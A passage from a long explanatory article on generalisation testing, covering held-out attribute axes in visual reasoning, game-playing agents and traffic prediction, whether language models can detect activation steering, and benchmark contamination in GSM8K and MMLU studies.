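| Attribute pairs | Two familiar attributes that never had rules together | 46.7% | 27.2% | 19.5 |
| Rule pairs | Two familiar rules that never occurred together | 63.9% | 41.9% | 22.0 |
| Rules | At least one rule | 63.4% | 19.0% | 44.4 |
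| Line type | Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 45.1 |
| Shape colour | Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 46.6 |
| Extrapolation | Sizes and colours beyond the training values | 69.3% | 17.2% | 52.1 |

The network was much better at combining familiar rules than at applying a familiar relation to an unfamiliar attribute. The extrapolation puzzles have the same abstract structure as the interpolation puzzles, so Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed at extrapolation because it couldn't perceive the new values properly. An average of all eight shifted scores, about 32%, would hide these differences.

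Each version also needs its own baseline. The network did slightly better on interpolation than on the neutral test, even though the interpolation test has new sizes and colours. Restricting these attributes to half as many values makes the puzzles easier. Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing raw scores between versions for this reason. The gaps aren't fully comparable either, because the held-out rules may be unusually hard. Among neutral puzzles with a single rule, the network solved 80.1% of those about the number of shapes but only 26.4% of those about their size.

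The 12.5% expected from random guessing may be too low a baseline. A network that was given only the eight candidate answers, not the grid, scored 22.4% on the neutral test. It must have used regularities in the answers, so a low score is weak evidence of reasoning even if it is above 12.5%.

*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) points out that a puzzle in the "rules" test may also mix new and old rules, so a model can rely on the old ones. If anything, then, the poor result on new rules in the original puzzles overstates how well models handle them. To avoid this mixing, the paper uses a simpler task with 40 rules, five of which appear only in the test.

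Barrett and colleagues then trained the network to solve each puzzle and also name its relations, objects and attributes. This improved accuracy on new rule pairs from 41.9% to 56.3% and on new attribute pairs from 27.2% to 51.7%. It didn't help with extrapolation, where accuracy fell from 17.2% to 15.5%. The extrapolation gap grew from 52 to 78 points almost entirely because the same-distribution score rose to 93.6%, so a growing gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become worse in new conditions.

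Later models have improved unevenly. The model in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (2025) beat the best earlier model by 19.4 points on new rule pairs, but extrapolation was still among the hardest tests. *Johnny* (2025) reports great progress on interpolation but limited performance on harder kinds of generalisation.

### Which property a model gets wrong

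Schott and colleagues asked models to report every property of a picture, such as an object's size, colour and position, rather than solve a puzzle whose one answer is either right or wrong. This shows whether a new value on one axis also worsens the predictions for the others.

They trained more than 2,000 models, covering 17 approaches, on four collections of pictures. In each collection, pictures exist for every combination of the properties. About 30% of the pictures were for training, close to the 81 cells in 256 of the sensor design. The composition test had familiar values in new combinations, the interpolation test had values between those in training, and the extrapolation test had values beyond them. The score for each property was

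R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

All the approaches did worse on shifted tests than on a random split, although the results varied. On pictures of simple rooms, models partly succeeded at composition and interpolation, but even there they failed at extrapolation. The partial success may be because the walls, floor and object are always in about the same place, so a model can identify each colour from a fixed part of the image.

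Pictures in these tests could have new values for several properties at once, so the researchers also scored pictures with exactly one new value. Models predicted the familiar properties nearly as accurately as on a random split, though accuracy varied more from model to model. Most of the error was in predicting the property with the new value. For example, if an object was further to the right than any in training, models could still predict its colour but not its position.

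The errors had a consistent direction, which this ratio measures:

r = |prediction − mean| / |true value − mean|

In one collection, horizontal positions run from 0 to 31, but training includes only 0 to 24, with a mean of 12. The ratio r is the predicted position's distance from that mean divided by the true position's distance from it. If an object is at 30 and the model predicts 21, then r = 9/18 = 0.5. Most values of r were between 0 and 1, so predictions for unfamiliar positions were usually too close to the training mean. A model that had learned how position affects an image wouldn't make this error.

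The result is encouraging for one-axis tests, because a failure on one property left predictions of the others largely intact. But it applies only when a single property is new, so it doesn't show that predictions would stay separate in the 67 cells of the sensor design with two or more new axes.

### Changing one axis at a time

Some recent benchmarks cover several axes but vary each separately. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play a simple platform game from its screen images, then changed only the game's appearance. The rules, physics and rewards stayed the same, so they could attribute any drop in performance to the visual change. They trained ten agents on each of the benchmark's 34 pairs of training and test settings.

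| What changed | Success in training setting | Success in test setting | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (brightness, hue, noise and others) | 83% | 11% | 86.8% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 80.5% |
| Colour of the layout | 86% | 32% | 62.8% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 53.3% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% | 30.9% |
| Appearance of the player's character | 76% | 60% | 21.1% |

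The sizes of these changes can't be compared on a common scale, so this isn't a general ranking of visual changes. A 180° hue shift is about as large as a hue shift can be, while replacing a skeleton with a clown may be a modest change.

The success rates should also be compared with those of an agent that ignores the screen and always moves right and jumps. It succeeds 59% of the time, although its jumps incur heavy penalties. Under new filters, the trained agents finished the course far less often than this. They still covered most of the course, and the distance they covered fell by only 11.7% on average, so measuring distance alone would have missed most of the failure. These figures are also optimistic, because Cherepanov and colleagues took each agent's best result at any point in training, even in the test setting. Someone who had to choose a version without seeing the test results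 would probably do worse.

In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used existing recordings of road traffic to create three shifted tests of predicting where vehicles will go. Each test shifts one axis: the number of irrelevant road users, the risk to the vehicle of interest, or the layout of the roads. For each axis, one function gives every scene a value and a second decides which scenes to hold out, usually those at an extreme. Each test has its own training run on about 45,000 scenes, so the design allows the three axes to be compared, but no test combines shifts on two or three of them.

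The test of irrelevant road users changes two things at once. Navarro and colleagues held out the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, then removed those road users from the held-out scenes. For one of the models, Wayformer, the error in predicted end points was 21% larger on these scenes than on familiar ones, compared with an increase of about 1% under a random split. This could be because the scenes came from busier places or because the removal disrupted the predictions. Testing on busy scenes left intact, and on ordinary scenes with the irrelevant road users removed, would separate the two causes.

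They also show why a small drop in performance is not enough to call a model robust. A simple predictor that used no information about the road or other vehicles got only 12% worse, but its error was more than four times Wayformer's. They therefore score each model's quality relative to the simple predictor, and its stability relative to the same model under a random split.

Even these scores can hide important differences. A model called MTR had a stability score of 0.991 in the test of irrelevant road users, where 1 means no change. The score averages five measures of error, and four of them were about 21% to 26% worse than on familiar scenes. The fifth, the collision rate, was 39% lower, presumably because removing road users left fewer to hit. Without the collision rate, the stability score would be about 0.93.

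### Damage of a new depth in a new place

Structural monitoring provides an example with two axes. Kapuria and Abhishek (2026), in *A Multi-Fidelity Convolutional Autoencoder—Transfer Learning Framework for Guided-Wave-Based Damage Diagnosis*, trained a network to find notches in an aluminium plate from ultrasonic waves that travel along it. The network estimates a notch's depth (severity) and location (site). The table gives R² for the simulated data.

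| Test | Signals | Depth | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-distribution | 119 | 0.993 | 0.935 |
| New depth | 198 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| New depth and location | 83 | 0.952 | 0.894 |

When only the depth was new, the network's estimates left 1.5% of the variation in depth and 1.4% of the variation in location unexplained. When the location was also new, these shares rose to 4.8% and 10.7%. The network still did well, and after further training on a small set of real signals, it got similar results on 26 laboratory measurements, with an R² of 0.985 for the size of the damage and 0.889 for its location.

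The drop from the second row to the third doesn't measure an interaction between location and depth, because no group has a new location and a familiar depth. New locations might be equally hard at every depth. They also require a different skill, because the training simulations used only four notch positions. A network can place a notch at a familiar location by choosing among those four, but it has to estimate a distance to place one at a new location.

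The same-distribution test is also a questionable baseline. Its location score was lower than the score for new depths, which is odd if new depths are harder. R² depends on how widely the true values are spread, so scores from different test sets aren't directly comparable. Leakage is also a risk. The researchers made six noisy copies of each of 198 simulated signals and divided the 1,188 results into 1,069 for training and 119 for testing. Neither number is a multiple of six, so at least one signal must have copies in both sets. If they split the copies at random, almost every test signal had a near copy in the training set.

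### Whether separation forces abstraction

A held-out test only measures what a model has learned, so separating training and test data on several axes does not force the model to learn an abstract rule. The model's weights depend on the training cases, so training does not penalize a shortcut that works in all 81 training cells but fails in the other 175.

Holding out values can make a detector more likely to learn a shortcut. In the sensor design, offsets, noise and attenuation all begin abruptly, while drift begins gradually. A detector trained on all four forms can't rely on a sudden onset, because it would miss the drifts. With drift held out, a sudden onset becomes a perfect sign of a fault in the training data. Testing on drift can then reveal a shortcut that holding out drift encouraged.

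Pressure to learn a broader rule has to come from the training data or from how researchers choose among models. In *KAGE-Bench*, agents trained on a black background lost 98.9% of their success when the background became purple, lime or indigo. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 18.8% on the same three new colours. Variety may not explain all of this improvement, since purple is also closer to red and blue than to black. Agents trained on a single photograph as the background lost only 9.6% on another photograph, and with three training photographs the loss disappeared. One photograph may already contain enough colours and textures to stop an agent relying on a uniform background. Training some agents on red alone would help separate the effect of variety from that of similarity.

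Del Río and colleagues provide more direct evidence from experiments on new combinations of shape and colour. Training on a quarter as many images with 216 colours gave far better results than training on the full set with 8, so colour variety mattered more than the number of images. Randomly shifting the hues of whole images improved results by as much as 15 points. Limiting each image to three colours improved them by as much as 14.8 points, but made the model worse at naming the colours.

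One possible explanation is that the 216-colour model was too small to memorise every combination of colour and shape. If so, shrinking the 8-colour model should have helped it, but when the researchers tried this, the model got worse on both familiar and new combinations. Enlarging the 216-colour model made it better.

They also separated variety from correlation by changing how many colours the cubes and cylinders shared while keeping the total number of colours fixed. Accuracy on new combinations tended to be lower when colour revealed more about shape (a correlation of −0.79), but when colour revealed a similar amount, having more colours still improved accuracy. Reducing the correlation between two attributes and adding more values of one are therefore separate ways to discourage a shortcut.

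Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reached a similar conclusion about variety and quantity in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They found that covering more combinations in training leads models to represent a picture as a sum of components, one for each property. They proved that a model with this structure can generalise perfectly from a small number of combinations. In the sensor design, nine components (a baseline plus two adjustments on each of the four axes) would be enough to describe all 81 familiar cells.

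This also suggests that varied combinations are not enough to prepare a model for new values. None of the nine components covers drift or the fourth group of machines, so the model would have to get those from somewhere else. Similarly, Barrett's network combined familiar rules much better than it handled new values. To prepare a model for new values on an axis, the training data need many values on that axis, so that the model can learn how they vary.

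A new random seed can change how a network does on shifted tests, so a researcher can also train several networks and keep the one that does best on a held-out axis. This helps only if one of the networks has learned a better rule, and it makes the held-out cases part of the development data. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 80% and each measured score has an independent standard error of 4 points, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average.

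The final test therefore needs values that played no part in choosing the model. With four values per axis, reserving one for choosing the model and another for the final test leaves two values for training instead of three, which reduces the training cells from 81 to 16. A designer who wants to select for generalisation without losing that much training variety needs more values on each axis.

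## A case in full: detecting changes inside a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding numbers to its internal state while it runs. Several groups have asked whether a model can detect this. The question makes a good test case because the researcher creates every disturbance and can set its site, form, duration and severity exactly.

### Steering as a disturbance

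A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the token's state is a long list of numbers, its activations. Steering adds another list of the same length, the steering vector, to the activations at one layer. If h(t) is the state of token number t, the formula has the same shape as the one for a disturbed sensor:

h'(t) = h(t) + α·v at layer k, for t0 ≤ t < t0 + d

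The layer k is the site, the method of building the vector v is the functional form, the number of tokens d is the duration, and the strength α is the severity.

A researcher can build a vector for London by recording a model's activations for "Tell me about London" and subtracting the average activations for a set of ordinary words. This method is called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Adding the vector to the model's activations on another prompt tends to push the answer towards London. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) injected concept vectors as "thoughts" to test whether models notice them, and found the most awareness in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models it tested.

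The axes are less independent than they look in the formula. Researchers usually compute a vector at the layer where they will add it, so a test at a new layer also uses a new vector. Activations also differ in size from layer to layer, so the same α can be a large disturbance at one layer and a small one at another. To change only the layer, a tester would have to keep the old vector and rescale it to the same fraction of the activations' usual length at the new layer.

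### Detection on new concepts

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report steering. They used vectors for 500 concepts at six strengths and added each one to the last token of the prompt, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The model had to answer a question such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" and name the concept. An eighth of the detection examples had no steering, and another eighth had a random vector with the same magnitude as a concept vector. The correct answer for both was that nothing had been injected.

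On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept for 71.2%. None of the models raised a false alarm on unsteered prompts. Some detected far fewer vectors, with Llama 3 8B detecting only 43.3%.

These scores are good evidence against memorisation of individual vectors. They are weaker evidence of generalisation to unfamiliar kinds of concept, because the training set already included verbs such as "jumping", abstract nouns such as "courage" and words in European and Asian languages. The test set had "running", "honor" and 65 words from 13 languages.

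A much smaller change to a model can also improve detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) trained a single vector on 400 concepts and added it permanently to the model. At the best layer, the vector raised detection on 100 new concepts by 74.7 percentage points without causing false alarms. One vector has little room to store 400 concepts separately, so the model probably had much of the ability already.

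### Directions or anomalies

Fonseca Rivera and Africa then tested Gemma 2 9B on vectors built by other methods, all rescaled to the same average length. The cosine in the table measures how closely a vector's direction matches that of the CAA vector for the same concept. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| How the vector is built | Cosine with CAA | Detected |
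|---|---|---|
| CAA (used in training) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Difference of cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.29 | 3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

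A model that detected anything unusual should have detected all of these vectors, since they were equally long. Detection depended on direction instead, so Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model had learned to detect particular directions, not anomalies in general. A new form's closeness to the training forms mattered here, as it did for image corruptions.

In their theory, direction should matter because, under simple assumptions, the best detector measures how far the activations have moved along an expected direction. At strength 2, a vector with a cosine of 0.29 moves them as far along that direction as an ordinary vector at strength 0.57. Gemma detected 94% of ordinary vectors at strength 2 and none at 0.5, so the theory predicts a detection rate near zero for the misaligned vector at strength 2. By the same arithmetic, the misaligned vector at strength 8 should be as easy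 to detect as an ordinary one at 2.3. The paper gives one detection rate for each method, so this prediction is untested.

Measurements inside the model support the conclusion. The disturbance caused by injecting a concept turned towards a direction shared by all the concepts as it passed through the later layers. Its cosine with that direction rose from about 0.2 to 0.75. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the final disturbance from the original vector. When they added the predicted disturbance directly at the last layer, the model's probability of reporting an injection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 under real steering. Adding the original vector there gave only 0.326.

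But the training data partly caused this result. The model had learned to answer "no" to random vectors, so its 0% detection rate on random directions shows that the training worked, and it may have learned to answer "no" to other unfamiliar directions too. A model trained without those examples might have become a more general anomaly detector. Missing the misaligned vectors is a failure if the model was meant to notice any steering, but if it was meant to recognise an injected concept, "no" may be a reasonable answer to a vector that contains little of that concept.

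### What the experiment held out

| Property | Training | Test | Held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 500 concepts | 121 others | Yes |
| Form | CAA, with random vectors as negatives | Eight other methods | Yes |
| Layer | One, at about two-thirds depth | The same layer in the main test | Not clearly |
| Position | Last token of the prompt | First, middle and last | Yes |
| Duration | One token | One token | No |
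| Strength | 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 | 1, 2, 4 and 8 | No |

The paper describes detection as robust at depths from 50% to 83%, but in the main experiment on depth, the researchers trained a separate detector for each layer. Gemma reached 98% at half depth and 100% at five-sixths. Much like the ceilings in tests of severity, these figures show what is achievable at each layer, but not whether a detector trained at one layer works at another. An appendix gives different figures for Gemma (12%, 88%, 91% and 87%, from the earliest layer to the latest) but doesn't make clear whether the researchers retrained the detector for each layer. If they didn't, it transferred well to the two layers nearest the one it was trained on and failed at the earliest.

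Gemma detected 88% of vectors on the first token, 93% on a middle token and 84% on the last. This suggests that the detector doesn't rely on where the vector acts in the prompt. Every disturbance lasted one token, so the test varied position but not duration.

### A general shift towards "yes"

A steered model can seem to detect steering because the vector makes it more likely to say "yes" to anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B, which had no special training for the task. They added concept vectors to a sentence and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there. With a strong vector in the first layer, its accuracy was 97.3% after they adjusted for its usual preference for "no".

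They then kept steering the model and asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" For each question they measured how far steering moved the model's score for "yes" relative to "no". Steering the first layer at the highest strength moved the score by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and 3.22 for the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by close to zero on average. The shift towards "yes" therefore accounted for all of the apparent detection.

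This bias is unlikely to explain the results in *Steering Awareness*. In Llama, steering in the middle and later layers moved answers slightly towards "no", and Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models seldom reported steering before training. However, training could have taught a model to say "yes" to any question when a concept vector is present. Asking the trained models unrelated factual questions under steering would test this. Naming the concept correctly doesn't show that a model detected the steering, because a vector for London can make the word "London" more likely even without detection.

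### Sham runs and matched perturbations

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combines several controls for such problems. In a sham run, the researcher asks all the same questions but changes nothing inside the model. If H is the share of steered runs in which the model reports a change and F is the share of sham runs in which it does, a standard measure of detection is

d' = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

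where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. A model that always reports a change has equal values of H and F, so its d' is zero.

A sham run doesn't show whether the model noticed the particular vector or only a general disruption. To find out, researchers compare the vector with a random one, usually of the same length. Ferrara argues that this comparison is too easy to pass because a random direction is almost at right angles to the directions the model uses, so it disrupts the model less at the same length. The fairer control is a random vector rescaled until it changes the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. The vectors in *Steering Awareness* matched only in length, so some of the undetected ones may have had less effect on the model. Ferrara's first study achieved the stricter match for only one of its eight main models, though a later study came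 within about 3% for all its models.

A third control gives an unsteered copy of the model only the visible text. In the later study, Llama named an injected pain vector in 4 of 120 trials under one wording at the highest strength. An unsteered copy, given only the text Llama had written under steering, named pain in 3 of the same 120. That text could therefore explain almost all of Llama's few correct reports.

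### Four hundred directions and six

Without special training, the eight models in Ferrara's first study did no better than chance at reporting changes. Ferrara then fine-tuned one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, on 400 directions and an equal number of sham runs. The fine-tuned model correctly classified all 100 runs with new directions and all 100 sham runs, for a d' of 5.15. A perfect score would make d' infinite, so testers often count half an error in each group. With 100 runs per group, the highest possible d' is then Φ⁻¹(0.995) − Φ⁻¹(0.005) = 5.15.

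A later study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), had a very different result. The reporter trained on vectors for pain, fear, joy, ocean and bread, and on one random direction. It had to pick the injected state from a list that included "nothing". Ferrara kept the visible text the same in every condition so that the model could not get the answer from its own words.

Qwen2.5-7B labeled the trained states correctly in every trial, but its accuracy was 0% to 6% on the new ones, which were sadness, anger, calm, music and a new random direction. It labeled sadness as pain every time and anger as fear 70% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B scored 100% on the trained states and 0% on the new ones.

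Naming a state is harder than detecting a change, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But even if any answer other than "nothing" counts as detection, Llama detected only about a quarter of the new states, and Qwen a little over half. The difference is most likely due to the variety of the training data. A model can learn six directions one by one, while training on 400 favours a more general rule. The first study's reporter also had no random vectors to reject in training, so it could have scored perfectly by responding to any disturbance.

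The errors fit the idea of a directional detector. In Qwen, sadness had a cosine of 0.51 with pain, and anger 0.53 with fear, while states far from every trained direction were mostly labeled "nothing". Ferrara cautions that the correct names for the new states were never right answers in training. The model may have told those states apart internally but learned to use only the familiar labels. Rewording the question raised Qwen's accuracy on anger to 51%, which suggests that the labels are part of the problem. The study also used only one split of the states into training and test sets.

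### Locating a disturbance

Hahami and colleagues steered one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one it was, a task the model can't pass by saying "yes" to everything. Its accuracy reached 88%, against 10% for guessing. When they steered two sentences at different strengths, Llama picked the more strongly steered one up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both results held only in the early layers, and accuracy fell to chance in later ones.

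Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues replaced concept vectors with meaningless disturbances in *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, a study from the research organisation LawZero. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate, while Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each one. Four models with no training for the task had to say which of two sentences was disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, all four were correct about 80% of the time or more, and the two Qwen models made no errors.

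A model might choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. The researchers checked this by asking which sentence was about a certain topic. The disturbed sentence was the right answer half of the time, so accuracy would have fallen to 50% if the model had always chosen it. Each model had a range of strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer more than 95% of these questions correctly. That range also gives a useful severity scale, from the weakest disturbance that has any effect on the answers to the strongest that leaves comprehension intact.

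The study also varied duration. Accuracy appeared similar for sentences of 15 tokens or more, and most models reached up to 90% with only three tokens. Because the study disturbed every layer at once, it provides no evidence about site. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), another version of the paper, reports that Olmo3.1-32B could already locate disturbances better than chance after its initial training on text, and exceeded 95% at every later stage.

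Identifying the form of the disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B improved as the disturbance became stronger, and its average accuracy at the highest strength was 57%. It recognised 99.2% of dropout cases but only 15.5% of noise cases because it was strongly biased towards the answer "dropout". When the options were "masking" and "jitter", it identified noise correctly 89.6% of the time.

These results are consistent with Ferrara's finding that untrained models fail to report changes. A model asked to locate a disturbance can compare the disturbed sentence with an undisturbed one, whereas a model asked whether anything changed has no such comparison to make. Hahami and colleagues found the same contrast within a single model. A model may also be able to locate a disturbance without knowing about an internal state. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) notes that cues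 in the input or generic anomaly detection are enough to solve some introspection tasks.

### Layer and form together

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) came closest to testing on several axes, in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They trained small Llama models to find the steered sentence among ten. Some models trained with vectors in layer 3 only and others with vectors in randomly chosen layers. In both groups, the vectors were either random noise or concepts. They then tested the models with vectors for 50 new concepts, in every third layer. The table gives average accuracy for the smallest model, which scored 9.6% before training.

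| Training vectors | Random layers | Layer 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts (familiar form at test) | 60.6% | 28.2% |
| Noise (new form at test) | 14.9% | 19.2% |

Either change alone removes most of the benefit of training. The interaction between them is +36.7 points only because one change leaves accuracy too close to 10% for the other to lower it much further.

The 28.2% may reflect very little transfer between layers. A model that scored 100% at layer 3 and 10%, the rate for guessing, at the other five layers tested would average 25%. Separate scores for each layer would show how much transfer there was. The results are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the round of training, out of three, that scored best on the test concepts.

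One trained model's accuracy at comparing the strengths of two vectors rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, although it had been trained only to find sentences. Hahami and colleagues describe this as generalisation to a new task. But each pair of sentences appeared twice with the strengths swapped, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The model may have stopped choosing the weaker vector without learning to choose the stronger one. The test also included a strength of 50, the only one in the study not used in training, where the maximum was 10. The published average combines results at this strength with results at familiar ones.

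### Short inputs and longer ones

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report the activation of a single neuron at a given token. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched the true values on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random number while the model was running. For most layers and positions, the reports no longer matched the neuron's value, so the model had been estimating it from other information that usually accompanies it. No test on unmodified text could have exposed this shortcut. Training the model to report the replacement values fixed most of the problem.

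They then trained models on inputs of 16 to 128 tokens and tested them on up to 512. Accuracy fell with length but did not collapse, and models trained on longer inputs lost accuracy more slowly. Accuracy fell more for reports of replaced values than for reports of natural ones.

There was no transfer to new layers or neurons. Even a model trained on every second layer failed on the layers in between. One possible reason is that the question identifies a neuron only by its number, and the model can't work out from an unseen neuron's number how to find its value. If so, the test would be unfair in the way critics of the "jump" split describe. The result for length is also limited, because the input became longer but the replacement still affected one neuron at one token. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a detector would handle a disturbance that lasts longer.

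### Combinations that remain untested

No published study appears to use a test set that differs from training on all four axes at once. The fine-tuning experiment by Hahami and colleagues covers two of them, layer and form. The other five pairs and every set of three have no separate results.

Duration and strength are probably the most useful pair to test together next, because a weak vector can act on many tokens. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's theory, the evidence from one token is proportional to the vector's strength, α. If tokens' activations vary independently, the evidence from n tokens is proportional to α√n. A vector at strength 0.5 on 16 tokens would then be as detectable as one at strength 2 on a single token. Gemma detected none of the single-token vectors at strength 0.5 and 94% at strength 2. A detector that combines evidence across tokens should therefore do far better on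 the 16-token case than one that has learned to examine each token separately.

Researchers can generate steered examples for every combination, so filling the empty cells would mainly take computing time. But some cells may be impossible for any detector. A vector added to an early token can affect the final answer only through later layers, which carry information between tokens, and a vector added at the last layer has no later layers to pass through. Tang and colleagues likewise found late layers and early tokens especially difficult. Low scores in such cells therefore need to be compared with the best score any detector could achieve there.

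## Language models whose training data are unknown

In the steering experiments, the researchers trained most of the detectors themselves, so they knew which concepts and vectors were new. Someone who tests a commercial language model doesn't know what is new to it, because the model was trained on a large part of the web and other material, and most developers don't publish the data.

Test designers can hold out a value on an axis, such as input length, only if they know that it doesn't occur in training. Suppose a designer writes addition problems with 40-digit numbers, assuming that no textbook has numbers that long. If the training data include a file of 50-digit sums, these problems don't test the model on inputs longer than those it was trained on. For the same reason, nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can calculate a generalisation gap.

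The training data may contain the test questions or close copies of them. This leakage, called contamination, lets a model score well by memorisation. Even without contamination, a model may have trained on so many questions of the same kind that a shortcut learned from them works on new ones. Most substitutes for a known split between training and test data address contamination but not shortcuts.

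| Substitute | What it can exclude | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Items written after the training cutoff (the date at which a model's data end) | Recall of those items | Shortcuts that work on any item of that style |
| Private items | Recall, until somebody leaks them | The same shortcuts, and differences in difficulty from the public test |
| Regenerated variants of public items | Recall of the original answer | Recall of the method, and changes in difficulty |
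| Altered rules | Success by the usual rule | Familiarity with the altered rule |
| Estimates of how common similar material is | Nothing with certainty, but they rank cases by likely familiarity | Differences in difficulty between common and rare cases |

Another kind of test changes the rules of a familiar task so that the usual answer is wrong. In base 9, for example, 27 + 35 = 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three units. A model that answers 62 has probably applied the ordinary rule, but it may have misunderstood the instruction or slipped back into the ordinary rule as people do. Asking it to count to twenty in base 9 would help to distinguish these explanations. A right answer isn't conclusive either, because the model may have been trained on lessons about base 9 from the web.

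### Searching for copies

The most direct check is to look for the test questions online. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They flagged the 13.8% of questions for which the search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A model could have trained on these questions, but the search does not establish that any model did. They also estimated that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than by comparing scores.

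They also hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked six models to restore it. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised, but a model can often guess a hidden word from the rest of the question. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran a similar check on tasks with two sentences. One model restored 43% to 70% of the hidden words exactly. This fell to 23% to 35% when they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, so most of the apparent recall had been copying from the other sentence.

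### Rewritten school maths

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains about 8,500 school maths word problems. By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on it, and many researchers suspected contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

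The GSM1k problems had to be as hard as the GSM8K problems, since harder problems would lower scores even without contamination. When annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorisation. But even Phi-2, a small model that dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so a model that has memorised some answers can still solve problems it hasn't seen.

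A test is hard to keep private. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the developers' servers, so they kept extra problems in reserve in case of a leak. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of names and numbers. Accuracy fell on these variants, though negligibly for some models, including GPT-4o. Adding an irrelevant remark to problems lowered accuracy by up to 65%. For example, when a problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average, models subtracted the five. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

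The evidence from the regenerated problems is weaker than it first looked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the 25 models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Performance changed significantly for only 8 of them. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for 4 of those 8. For one model, Phi-2, the drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests weak arithmetic rather than a failure to understand the problem.

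A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With only 100 original problems, the standard error for a model that scores 80% is 4 points, without adjusting for the pairing of each problem with its own variants. The reanalysis also doesn't cover the irrelevant remarks, which caused the largest drops.

All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from the original study, so these results are a poor guide to later models. The strongest models of 2024 already showed almost no drop on GSM1k, so we are unlikely to learn much about their successors from either test. *GSM-Agent* (2025) made GSM8K problems harder by requiring models to search for the facts, and the best scores were 68.5% for o3 and 66.8% for GPT-5. These scores aren't evidence that the models had memorised GSM8K, because searching is an additional task.

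### Chess positions from common to bizarre

Instead of trying to prove that an item is new, a tester can grade items by how much similar material probably exists. In a study from January 2026, later extended with data from March, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did this with 500 chess positions in each of three categories:

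- Familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Near positions come from ten random legal moves by each side and don't occur in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

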